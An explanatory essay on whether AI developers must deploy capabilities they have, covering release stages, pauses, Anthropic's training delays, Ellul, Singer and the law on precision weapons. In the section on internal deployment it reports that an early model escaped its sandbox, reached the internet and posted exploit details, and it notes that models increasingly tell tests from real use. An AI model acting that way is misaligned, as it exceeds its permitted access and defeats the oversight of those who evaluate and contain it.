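# Restraint in deploying capability: whether being able to do something obliges one to do it, and the case for going slower

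## What it means to hold a capability back

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that it would postpone training its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive and not a response to any security incident.

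Holding a capability back means deliberately choosing to limit, delay or not use an ability one has or could soon have. Governments have faced this choice with weapons and biologists with experiments, so much of the argument about it is older than AI. AI developers now face it repeatedly, with products that are very expensive to build and that their competitors are also building.

### Capability, deployment and restraint

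A capability is something an actor or AI system can do, whether or not it ever does it. The glossary definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes how competently the system performs the task and under what conditions. Competence matters because two systems that can do the same task may differ greatly in how often they succeed. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, on one test built on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Claude Mythos Preview produced 181. Both models can write such attacks, but only the later one does it often enough to make withholding it a serious question.

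The conditions matter because a developer can hold back only what it knows about or suspects. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Deployment means putting a capability to use. The same glossary ties the word to making a system available to users in real-world settings, and most readers will take "users" to mean customers. The term also has to cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own model for its own work. Otherwise a company that constantly ran a powerful model in its own laboratories would count as holding it back.

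### The points at which a developer can stop

A developer takes several steps to get from a research idea to a file that anyone can download, and can stop before any of them. A developer who holds back can nearly always go ahead later, having lost time and whatever that time was worth, but each step taken makes going ahead harder to reverse.

The earliest stage at which a laboratory can hold a capability back is research, where it can decline to look for a technique, or find it and leave it out of its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has adopted a check of the second kind. Before a significant algorithmic advance goes into training, according to the article, the company assesses whether the advance is safe and whether people can monitor the result. A laboratory can keep a discovery secret, but its staff will still know the method, and some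 of them will change employers. Not looking for the technique avoids this risk, though the laboratory then has to guess what it is giving up.

Training comes next, and its first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports Amodei saying in an interview that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. A developer can hold back by not starting, which leaves no model for anyone to steal or misuse, or by stopping a run partway. When the run ends, the model exists as a set of learned parameters, called weights. The developer can still lock these away or delete them, but it cannot rule out theft while they exist, and deleting them does not erase the knowledge of how to make them again.

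The company can then use a finished model internally to write code or run experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about this internal deployment, describes systems used only in this way as the ones that outside researchers understand least. Undoing such a model's work is much harder than switching it off, because by then its code is in the company's systems and its research may have shaped the next model. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current decisions about internal use determine future external capabilities. Internal use can also have effects outside the company. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's own documentation, that an early version of Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during internal use, reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites.

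For the steps that follow, a useful historical source is Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. She sorted systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 by six levels of access:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, where users type into a page that the developer runs
- access through a cloud service or programming interface
- downloadable
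- fully open, with training data and other components included

Her scale starts with a model that already exists, so it includes internal use under "fully closed". That is too coarse for 2026, when developers decide separately whether to use a model themselves and whether to sell it. The levels are also unevenly spaced in how much a developer can take back. A developer can withdraw a model from a programming interface about as easily as from a hosted page, but can take back almost nothing once people have downloaded it.

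Restricted access gives a model only to selected users, often with extra conditions. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it opened to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive security work. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off one user or all of them. Solaiman points out that access can still spread beyond the selected users, because users share passwords and screens, and researchers who receive the weights may pass them on within their own circles. The developer also cannot take back what a user has already learned. If a user has learned of an unrepaired flaw in a bank's software, the risk depends heavily on who that user is.

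General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra before general release over safety concerns its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. A developer can still reverse a general release as long as it hosts the model. Solaiman notes that Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after people pointed to risks such as disinformation.

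The reversal can also happen on a much larger scale. After receiving a US government order on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 from 1 July, with added filters against cybersecurity misuse. But outputs from before a shutdown remain in circulation, and a rival that has collected enough of them can copy part of the capability through distillation, which is training one model to imitate another's answers.

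Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Solaiman observes that downloading also makes it easier to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters, and makes misuse hard to track. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the relevant capability for such a release is the most that a well-resourced outsider could draw out of the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a stop. By this measure, the same model can be below the threshold on a company's servers and above it once the weights are public.

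Some developers lose control of a model's weights before they plan to release them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Two proposals try to gather information before the weights are released, since a release can't be undone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses trials of partial access before a full open release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

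### Forms of restraint

A developer that stops at one of these points also has to settle for how long, and for whom.

Renunciation means giving up a capability with no end date and no condition for taking it up again. A company would renounce a capability if it deleted a model and promised never to train another like it. Amodei rejects renunciation for AI as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

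A pause stops training, use or release, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait is a fixed pause. After training a model that advances the frontier (the highest general capability at the time), the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. A fixed pause is simple to state and fairly simple to check, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned anything.

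Pausing until a condition is met avoids that problem but raises the question of who decides whether it has been met. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report. Amodei called the delay painful, but the company itself had set the condition, run the tests and decided that the result was good enough.

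Staged release spreads access over time. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between the stages. It withheld the full model in February without a plan for staged release, then adopted one in May. Restricted access limits who may use a model, with or without a schedule for widening access. Developers can combine the two, as Anthropic did when it planned to refine its safeguards on a less risky model before offering models of Mythos Preview's class more broadly.

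Pacing means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up, whereas a pause stops a particular training run, model or use. Amodei would pace the industry by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He opposes a pause in AI development, yet his company has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These positions are consistent, because a company can pause one activity for some weeks to slow overall development without believing that all development should stop.

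### What only looks like restraint

An outsider who sees that a company has not released something cannot infer that the company is holding it back, because there are at least four other explanations.

A company shows restraint only when it holds back an ability that it has, could soon have, or has reason to suspect it has. If a start-up promises, for the public's safety, never to release its virus-designing model, but the model cannot design a virus, the start-up has given up nothing. A company with the chips, data and staff to train such a model by spring can hold back by not training it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned out to lack the ability that Anthropic's staff feared, but the week's delay was still restraint because the company acted on a reasonable suspicion.

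A company may also delay a release for commercial reasons unrelated to safety. For example, it might finish a video model in March but launch it in September because, until new chips arrive, the model costs more to run than customers will pay. Anthropic delayed Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but the cause is uncertain. Amodei gave no launch date and, according to The Decoder, no safety reason. He did remark that a smaller, cheaper Anthropic model already matched the previous Opus.

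Motives are often mixed, and a claim of danger can be good advertising. The developer Simon Willison made that point about Mythos Preview, though he expected that the caution was warranted. One workable test of restraint is whether the company would still hold the capability back if the commercial obstacle disappeared.

Secrecy is easier to mistake for restraint, since it can involve real self-discipline. Picture a trading firm that trains a model to predict share prices, tells nobody, and lets the model manage the firm's money from the first day. The public sees nothing, and the firm is using the capability to the full. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that economic and strategic incentives may quickly increase the number of AI systems that companies deploy only internally, so the confusion is likely to matter more. (Secrecy can serve restraint, as when a laboratory keeps a dangerous method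 to itself and also does not use it. The second half is what counts.)

Last, the company may be obeying an order, even one it thinks is mistaken. The Fable 5 shutdown was much like this. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, and the company disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too. In *AI #173*, the commentator thezvi counted "day seven of this pause". "Pause" is a fair description of the stop, but the stop rested on the government's judgement rather than Anthropic's.

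Restraint is voluntary when an actor could lawfully go ahead but chooses not to. It is required when a law or order forbids going ahead, so the decision to hold back belongs to whoever made the rule. Amodei covers both kinds when he asks whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. His proposed legislation would let regulators block commercial releases, and internal training or deployment, if they judged the risks unacceptable. A company that campaigns for such a law is in a mixed position, because it voluntarily seeks a rule that would later bind it.

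None of these distinctions settles whether holding back is right. The first question is whether an actor may refrain at all, or whether being able to do something valuable creates a duty to do it. Believers in a technological imperative go further and hold that people will do, or ought to do, whatever they can. The second question is whether an actor that may refrain should do so, given the harms and benefits of delay. The third is whether refraining achieves anything if others do not refrain. The engineer Chip Huyen doubted in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release was much use, because others could easily replicate the work, and *Beyond the Binary* estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months. A LessWrong post, *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, disputes the usual conclusion that a careful company that paused alone would merely hand the lead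 to a careless one.

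## Does being able to do something mean one should?

People who say that a developer has to use a new capability may be predicting that somebody will use it, describing how people who can solve a problem are drawn to solving it, or claiming that leaving the capability unused would be wrong. The phrase "technological imperative" covers all three meanings, and an argument that starts with one of them often ends with another.

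The neatest statement of the norm that being able to do something means one should is the subtitle of a 1967 paper by the planner Hasan Ozbekhan, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. Ozbekhan was describing an attitude he wanted to change. He calls the title "almost a riddle" and traces it to a civilisation that views technology as triumphant. His remedy was normative planning, in which people first decide what they want and then judge what is feasible in light of that.

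### What can be done will be done

Writers on technology often credit the physicist Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, with the prediction that what can be made will be made. The French law professor Jacques Ellul developed a theory of the same idea. He used "technique" for any standardised means to a fixed result, including police files as well as machines. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he argued that a technique is "necessarily used as soon as it is available ...".

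His main example is the atomic bomb. He argued that building a power station involves every problem of building a bomb and more, so anyone pursuing atomic energy had to develop the bomb first, and a state with such a powerful instrument was led to use it. In the revised edition he quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the bomb in 1960, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." The engineering claim is doubtful, because physicists ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before any bomb exploded, and reactors made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

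Ellul's example of the police is stronger. He argued that once the police have good methods of surveillance, they will apply them to everybody, because they have to watch every citizen to be sure of catching every criminal. He cites a 1951 press conference at which the prefect of police described files on anyone the police had ever suspected, even if no legal proceeding had followed. Here a capability did spread well past its first purpose, though somebody still had to decide to keep the files.

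Ellul's reasons support a weaker claim than his law. Research is expensive, so whoever paid for it wants a return in money, prestige or force. Problems are urgent, so nobody takes the time to trace side effects before applying a remedy. People sometimes withstand these pressures. Ellul writes that a person must either use a technique according to its own rules or not use it at all, and restraint requires only the second option. He also admits that people abandon techniques that turn out badly, but he attributes this to some further technical advance, which makes it hard to see what could count against him. If farmers replace a pesticide with a better one, the law holds, and if they stop spraying, someone can describe farming without the pesticide as a new technique. Ellul is more cautious in his later book, *The Technological System*. He sees "a world of difference" between discovering something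 in a laboratory and applying it everywhere, and notes that many discoveries that once seemed possible never materialised.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a narrower prediction, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding affects which capabilities arrive first, but general advances in instruments and understanding eventually make a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A physically possible capability might be too difficult to reach however long people try, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues.

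Because of its qualifying clause, the conjecture would predict nothing if all research stopped. If governments banned only one line of research, it would predict that the ban eventually fails, because neighbouring fields would keep making the forbidden technology cheaper to develop. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to renounce a single capability permanently, although governments and scientists have left some feasible technologies alone. It is much less of a problem for delay, since the conjecture contains no dates and a developer could accept it while holding a model back for ten years. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws around them. The conjecture is also difficult to test, because a believer can always say that a missing capability has not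 been obtained yet.

Technological change can still feel inevitable to those who live through it. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) attributes this feeling to what he calls technological drift. He retells Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. They chose the machines deliberately, because a fast annual roundup made the old winter herding unnecessary. The reindeer then became wild again, and the herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Families who could not keep paying for the machines sold their animals. A highly equal community very quickly became unequal, without anyone choosing that result. On this account, people choose a machine for its immediate benefit and adapt to its other effects. Restraint remains possible, but mostly early on, because those who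 stand to lose often find out only after the change has happened.

### The pull of a solvable problem

At a hearing about his security clearance in April 1954, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success.

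In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon, but still wrote that they hoped its development could "be avoided". He testified that they had essentially one design in mind and did not think hard about whether there might be others. In 1951 physicists found a much better design, which was the one he called technically sweet.

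The episode is good evidence that an elegant solution can move people who had objected on moral grounds. It also shows that people can resist that appeal, since in 1949 the same people advised against an all-out effort to build something they thought they could probably build. The appeal of a solution may explain why people pursue it, but it doesn't justify them, just as a burglar's fascination with a lock doesn't justify opening it. If Oppenheimer was right that people usually argue about what to do with a technical success only after achieving it, a laboratory that might want to hold back would do well to have that argument while the work is still a proposal.

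### From "can" to "ought"

The norm seems plausible partly because it resembles a respectable principle, "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. The principle means that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If floods have closed every road, a doctor has no duty to reach her clinic by noon. Ozbekhan's riddle reverses the principle by going from ability to duty, but the converse of a true statement can be false. Every whale is a mammal, for example, but most mammals are not whales.

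The converse is worse than unproven, because it leads to absurd results. A laboratory that can release a model can usually also leave it unreleased. If being able to do a thing created a duty to do it, the laboratory would have a duty to release the model and a duty not to. It cannot do both, and since ought implies can, it cannot have a duty to do both. (This last step assumes that someone who has two duties has a duty to fulfil the pair, which some philosophers deny. Even so, a principle that recommends both releasing and not releasing is no help to anyone deciding.)

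The principle that being able to do something means one should do it creates conflicting duties whenever money or time is short. This is true even if, as a defender may argue, the principle covers only using technology and so never requires refraining. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 specialised chips free for one month. It could train a larger language model or a model that predicts which chemicals are poisonous, but either job would occupy every chip for the whole month. The principle gives the laboratory a duty to do each, so it will fail in one duty even if the chips never stand idle. Laboratories, hospitals and governments face such choices all the time. To choose, they need to rank what is worth doing, and being able to do something only makes it one of the options to rank.

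A weaker claim is that an ability gives a pro tanto reason to use it, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. Neither refutation applies to this claim, because reasons can conflict in a way that final duties may not. But it is doubtful that the ability itself gives even a small reason. If a model can write a thousand personalised blackmail letters an hour, an upgrade that doubles the rate gives its owner no more reason to send them. When a program learns to read X-rays, the reason to use it is the benefit to patients. Some people think that exercising a skill or satisfying curiosity is good in itself. They may be right, but that is a claim about value, and they have to defend it as one. Bostrom avoids the word "progress" for a related reason. The word suggests that things are getting better, which growing capability does not guarantee.

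The prediction that people will use whatever they invent doesn't justify the norm that they should, either. If people could not refrain from using what they invent, they would have no duty to refrain, but they would also deserve no credit for going ahead. Hoos (1968) noted in *Technology and Morals*, a University of California working paper, that this kind of determinism would rule out further discussion. If the prediction is only that someone will go ahead, each actor can still decline.

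### The missing premise

The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto set out in 1990 what goes wrong when people treat technology as if it gave orders. His argument has four steps:

1. Technology influences what people value and how they behave, and so it appears to issue commands to them. Determinists are right about this.
2. Every such command is conditional on some value premise. It applies only to someone who wants, or ought to want, what the technology would bring about.
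3. People may reject the value premise.
4. They therefore need not obey the command, and the principle that they should realise every technological possibility is invalid.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives an account of how devices work that supports this step. A statement of how a device performs its function is purely descriptive, and it becomes part of an argument about what to do only when someone has a goal the device could serve. For example, the fact that a thicker cable carries more current safely is a reason to use one only for someone who wants the extra current.

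Take the sentence "we can train a larger model, so we must". It has a fact at one end and a duty at the other. Someone who meant it as an argument about medicine would have to fill the gap with something like this:

1. We can train a larger model.
2. A larger model would speed up the search for new antibiotics.
3. We ought to speed up that search.
4. Nothing else we could do would speed it up as well.
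5. The costs and dangers of training the model do not outweigh the gain.
6. So we must train a larger model.

The third line is the value premise. A company might name revenue as the value and a government might name staying ahead of a rival, and each version would need different evidence. A researcher could agree that the world needs antibiotics and still reject the fourth line, because an existing model or a larger budget for ordinary laboratories would meet that need.

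Niiniluoto's argument shows that people are free to reject a value premise, not that they should, and the antibiotics premise is a very good one. Supporters of speed therefore lose little by stating their premises, since the serious case for speed has always rested on the benefits. Supporters of restraint have to state theirs too. "This model could help someone build a weapon, so we must withhold it" also omits several premises, including how likely the misuse is and what everyone else would lose from the delay.

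A more troublesome objection is that technology helps form the values people are supposed to use to judge it. Niiniluoto accepted this, rejecting both determinism and pure voluntarism, the view that people direct technology from outside by free choice. Winner, following Karl Marx, points out that people came to regard soap as a necessity only when industry began to manufacture it. A company whose investors and customers expect a larger model every year may likewise find that everyone it deals with has already accepted the premise in the third line. That makes the premise hard to reject and is a reason to examine such premises before people come to depend on the product, but it does not make the inference valid.

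Ozbekhan would have planners settle norms before anyone asks what is feasible. That seems too strict as a complete method, because people often learn what they want by seeing what is possible. A planner in 1960 probably wouldn't have listed a searchable index of the world's documents among society's goals. New abilities can be a good reason to revise norms, as long as someone actually revises them.

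### Why the pull is strong in medicine

In medicine the value premise is so familiar that people rarely state it. In 1968 the economist Victor Fuchs used "technological imperative" to describe physicians' desire to do everything they have been trained to do, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. This desire is a motive, like Oppenheimer's, but in a hospital it is easily mistaken for a duty because physicians already have a duty to care for their patients.

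Suppose a man with ordinary back pain visits a clinic that has just bought a scanner. Last year the doctor would have advised him to keep moving and come back in six weeks. This year he asks for a scan, and she has to explain why he doesn't need one. If she gives in, the scan may show a harmless irregularity that leads to more tests and perhaps an operation. The historian Lewis Mumford, whom Ellul quotes, observed that anaesthetics similarly led surgeons to perform superfluous operations. Presumably pain had discouraged patients from agreeing to surgery they didn't need.

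In 2002 the philosopher Bjørn Hofmann asked whether health care has a technological imperative. He answered, roughly, that technology strongly influences medical decisions but people remain responsible for them. Ordinary practice supports this view. Patients refuse treatments that would prolong their lives, and doctors switch off ventilators that they could keep running. In both cases the physician's duty is to the patient, so having the equipment is a weak reason to use it when it doesn't help them.

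### What an ability changes

Being unable to help is a complete excuse for not helping, and a person who gains the ability loses that excuse.

Suppose a company's new model can find security flaws in hospital software. A year earlier, nobody could have blamed the company for a flaw that a hospital had failed to repair. Now criminals exploit such a flaw to shut down a hospital's systems, and the administrator asks why the company didn't share its model. The company owes her an answer. It may have a good one, such as that criminals would have used the model too and hospitals take months to install repairs, or a poor one, such as that nobody at the company had thought about hospitals. Owing her an answer doesn't by itself mean the company did wrong.

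If the company had released the model and criminals had used it to find the flaw, the same administrator could have asked why the company had not waited. Whoever can do something is answerable both for doing it and for not doing it. Whether the company had a duty to act also depends, much as in cases of rescue, on how badly the hospitals needed help, what burdens or risks helping would have involved, and whether anyone else could have helped.

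## When an ability does create a duty to use it

Rescue is the clearest case of an ability that creates a duty to use it. Singer (1972) built a general argument on such a case in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, and he pointed out that its share of the Concorde airliner's development costs had already passed £275 million.

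### Singer's principle and its conditions

Adapted to cover any ability, the argument goes like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad.
2. If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do it.
3. By using this ability, we can prevent some of that suffering and death.
4. Using it would not sacrifice anything morally significant.
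5. So we ought to use it.

Singer supports the second premise with the example of a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter next to the child's death. Singer also defends a more demanding version of the premise, on which people must help unless they would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. He says his argument about famine needs only the milder version. The argument that an ability can create a duty to use it also needs only that version.

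Ability appears only in the third premise. The duty to rescue a drowning child arises because the child is in danger, and it falls on those who are able to help. A strong swimmer walking past an empty pond has the same ability as one walking past a drowning child, but has no duty to enter the water.

The argument works only if several conditions hold. The harm must be serious, and helping must not require too great a sacrifice. The means must be effective, so a man who can't swim has no duty to jump into deep water. There must also be no better way to get the same result. Singer doesn't list this condition, but it follows from his principle, which requires only that someone get the child out of the water. If a lifebuoy is hanging beside the pond, the man may throw it and stay dry. Finally, helping must not do comparable harm to anyone else. Singer counts such harm as a sacrifice, along with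 doing anything wrong in itself, so his principle gives no duty to a driver who can reach the pond in time only by running over a cyclist.

Singer argues that distance does not excuse people from the duty to help, and neither does the presence of others who could help but don't. What others actually do is relevant, because those who give later need only make up what is still missing. A laboratory could therefore be excused if a rival had already handed over the cure, but not merely because a rival could have.

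Many people accept the pond example but resist the rest of the argument, because the principle keeps applying however much they have already given. Singer concludes that, as the world is, people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. Someone could avoid that conclusion by holding that each person has to do only a fair share. This would limit how much a company has to give up over the years, but it hardly excuses a company that could save many lives for the price of a week's computing.

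### Must an army that owns precise weapons use them?

Lawyers have debated a narrower version of the question since at least the early 1990s: whether a state that owns bombs accurate enough to hit one building and spare the next must use them.

Precision weapons are much more accurate than older bombs. For a fighter-bomber diving from medium altitude in 1944, the radius within which half of all bombs landed was at least 305 metres, according to an essay on Just Security, a website about law and national security. For precision weapons in the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo campaign, it was about three metres.

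The relevant rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan an attack to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. A separate rule forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. An attack can satisfy that rule and still be unlawful if the commander could feasibly have harmed fewer civilians.

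*Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (Schmitt, 2005) concludes that a well-equipped army has a heavier legal burden than a poorly equipped one, because what an army can feasibly do depends on what it owns. States have no legal duty to buy precision weapons, though Schmitt allows that they may have a moral duty to buy what they can afford. A state that has precision weapons need not always use them, even when one is ready and would reduce harm to civilians. For example, a commander who expects a long war may save the most accurate laser-guided bombs for cities and use more plentiful satellite-guided ones elsewhere. But the price of a bomb does not excuse a failure to use it. Once forces have the equipment in the field, Schmitt writes, they must use it if it is available, makes good military sense and will minimise the effect on civilians.

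Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross but writing in his own name, takes a stricter view in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. He agrees that states need not buy precise weapons, but holds that they must use the ones they have whenever this is practically possible. He acknowledges that most legal writers disagree. Some object that this duty would bind only the side with better weapons, when the laws of war should bind both sides equally. Quéguiner answers that the law exists to protect civilians, and that the word "feasible" already makes the standard depend on each side's means.

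How much Schmitt and Quéguiner disagree depends on what "practically possible" means. If a commander can call it impractical to use a bomb today because he will need it in a city next month, they nearly agree. If the phrase means only that the bomb is on the aircraft and will work, Quéguiner would sometimes require a commander to use a bomb that Schmitt would let him save.

*Precision Guided Munitions and Collateral Damage* (Lucas, 2003), a thesis by a US Air Force major, presents a harder case. A commander has one satellite-guided bomb left and two very valuable targets. One is heavily defended and has no civilians near it. The other is lightly defended and surrounded by civilians. Lucas would let the commander use the guided bomb on the heavily defended target, which protects the pilot and makes success more likely, and drop unguided bombs on the other, though they will probably harm more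 civilians. He concludes that no blanket rule requires guided weapons in cities, but that the law may require them in a particular attack, depending on supplies, enemy jamming and the weather. Weather matters because lasers can't penetrate cloud, which covered Kosovo for about two-thirds of the 1999 campaign.

Lucas's verdict on the two targets may be right if a few civilians are near the lightly defended one, but probably not if it is next to a crowded market. Choosing that target protects the pilot by endangering those civilians, and Schmitt thinks that forces can reasonably be asked to accept more risk as the expected harm to civilians grows.

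The Just Security essay is more tentative about whether any such duty exists. It asks whether an army would have to use up all its accurate weapons before using any others, and notes that the rules on weapons mostly forbid things rather than require them. It favors approaching the duty case by case instead of defining it in advance.

An attacker owes civilians protection, but none of these writers thinks that owning a precise weapon by itself creates a duty to use it. Quéguiner's examples show that commanders can often protect civilians without new equipment. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In 1991, commanders advised pilots to attack bridges from an angle at which bombs released too early or too late should fall into the river instead of on houses. A precise bomb gives commanders another way to spare civilians, so an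 attack that didn't spare them is harder to excuse.

The duty to take precautions in choosing weapons also applies only to people who plan or decide on an attack. It doesn't require anyone to use a weapon, as the Just Security article notes, and a commander who calls off the attack complies with it. The closest parallel in AI is therefore a duty to use safeguards. A company that releases a model and has a filter that would block most requests for help with weapons should use the filter or explain why it can't. The law on precision weapons doesn't support the claim that the company must release the model.

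A duty that comes with having a capability can also discourage people from acquiring it. The Just Security article raises the concern that states would put their money into less accurate weapons to avoid the obligation. Quéguiner replies that armies want precision mainly for military reasons and will keep developing it. That reply is convincing for bombs, but it would be less convincing for an AI company deciding whether to run a test that might reveal a useful ability, if finding one would oblige the company to help people who can't pay.

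### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armed forces sometimes have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. Erich Riesen sets out the argument in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. Strawser starts from a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds roughly that a state should not expose its soldiers to deadly risks it could avoid. He concludes that if a military action is just, and a drone could replace a crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability, the military ought to use the drone.

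This argument has much the same structure as Singer's. A pilot's death is a serious harm, the drone is an effective way to prevent it, and the military gives up little. The argument holds only if the action is just, because nobody has a duty to do something wrong more safely.

Riesen extends the principle from deadly risk to psychological and moral risk, meaning trauma and the burden of being to blame for wrongful deaths. He then applies it to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He argues that a state fighting a just war would have strong moral reasons to use such a weapon if the weapon followed the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled systems do on average. He thinks any case for a ban has to outweigh these reasons, but he doesn't claim that they are decisive.

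The psychological premise has some support. *Is There a Duty to Use Drones?* (Gross, 2015) reviews research suggesting that soldiers find killing at close range far more traumatic than killing from a distance. But drone pilots already kill from a distance, so this research doesn't show how much more trauma an autonomous weapon would spare them.

Strawser himself rejects the extension. He thinks other moral reasons can override his principle, and that the objections to autonomous weapons do, including that machines lack moral judgement. Riesen answers that people could make the judgements beforehand, for example about what counts as surrender, and that only testing can show whether a machine applies them reliably.

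Eggert (2022) gives a different reply in *Handle With Care*. She argues that the weapon should be judged by whether it could spare people who have a moral right not to be harmed, rather than by whether it obeys the laws of war. Those laws permit soldiers on both sides to kill, even those fighting for an unjust cause, and they permit some unintended killing of civilians. She thinks there are good reasons to be this permissive with human beings, who may be under duress or deceived about the war. These reasons don't extend to a machine, because it is never frightened or deceived in that way.

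Eggert's reply undermines any argument that a weapon is morally acceptable because it complies with the law, and Riesen bases his technical standard on the law. The reply has less force against an argument that compares an autonomous weapon with the crewed aircraft it would replace. If the autonomous weapon would harm no more innocent people, and the military will carry out the attack either way, the pilot's safety still counts in favour of using it. Eggert could answer that the attack may be wrong with either weapon, in which case the remaining duty is to call it off.

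### A model that finds treatments or software flaws

Suppose an AI company has a new model that is good at proposing drugs for a strain of tuberculosis that resists existing antibiotics, and at finding security flaws in hospital software.

Tuberculosis is a serious harm, but it is less clear that the model is an effective way to prevent it. Chemists have to make the molecule it proposes and doctors have to test it, often for years, so the company's contribution saves lives only if somebody is ready to do that work. If a charity has a laboratory and money waiting, running the model for a week might do a great deal of good at little cost. The company may lose revenue if its chips are busy with paying customers, but on Singer's view a slightly smaller profit is not a morally significant sacrifice, though closing the company's safety team to pay for the work might be.

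So the company probably ought to help the charity. It can run the model itself and hand over a list of molecules. Nobody outside the company needs access to the model, which might also be able to propose poisons.

Now suppose the model finds a flaw that would let an intruder shut down the records of 400 hospitals, and the software's manufacturer can fix the software at 50 hospitals a week. The company ought to warn the manufacturer privately, since doing so takes almost no effort. If the company instead released the model to everyone that day, criminals could use it to find the same flaw, and after a week 350 hospitals would still be open to attack. A general release would protect the hospitals less well than a private warning and would endanger their patients. If criminals already had an equally good model, though, keeping this one secret would protect very few hospitals, and the people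 defending them would need it quickly.

### Risk to people who did not agree to it

Even if a company helps some people by releasing a model, it may endanger others who will never use it, whereas the man who wades into the pond to save someone endangers nobody else.

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescue parties, each driving to save five people from a rising tide. The first has to leave behind one person in danger elsewhere. The second can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. If either party drives on, one person dies and five live, but most people think that the first may drive on and the second must stop.

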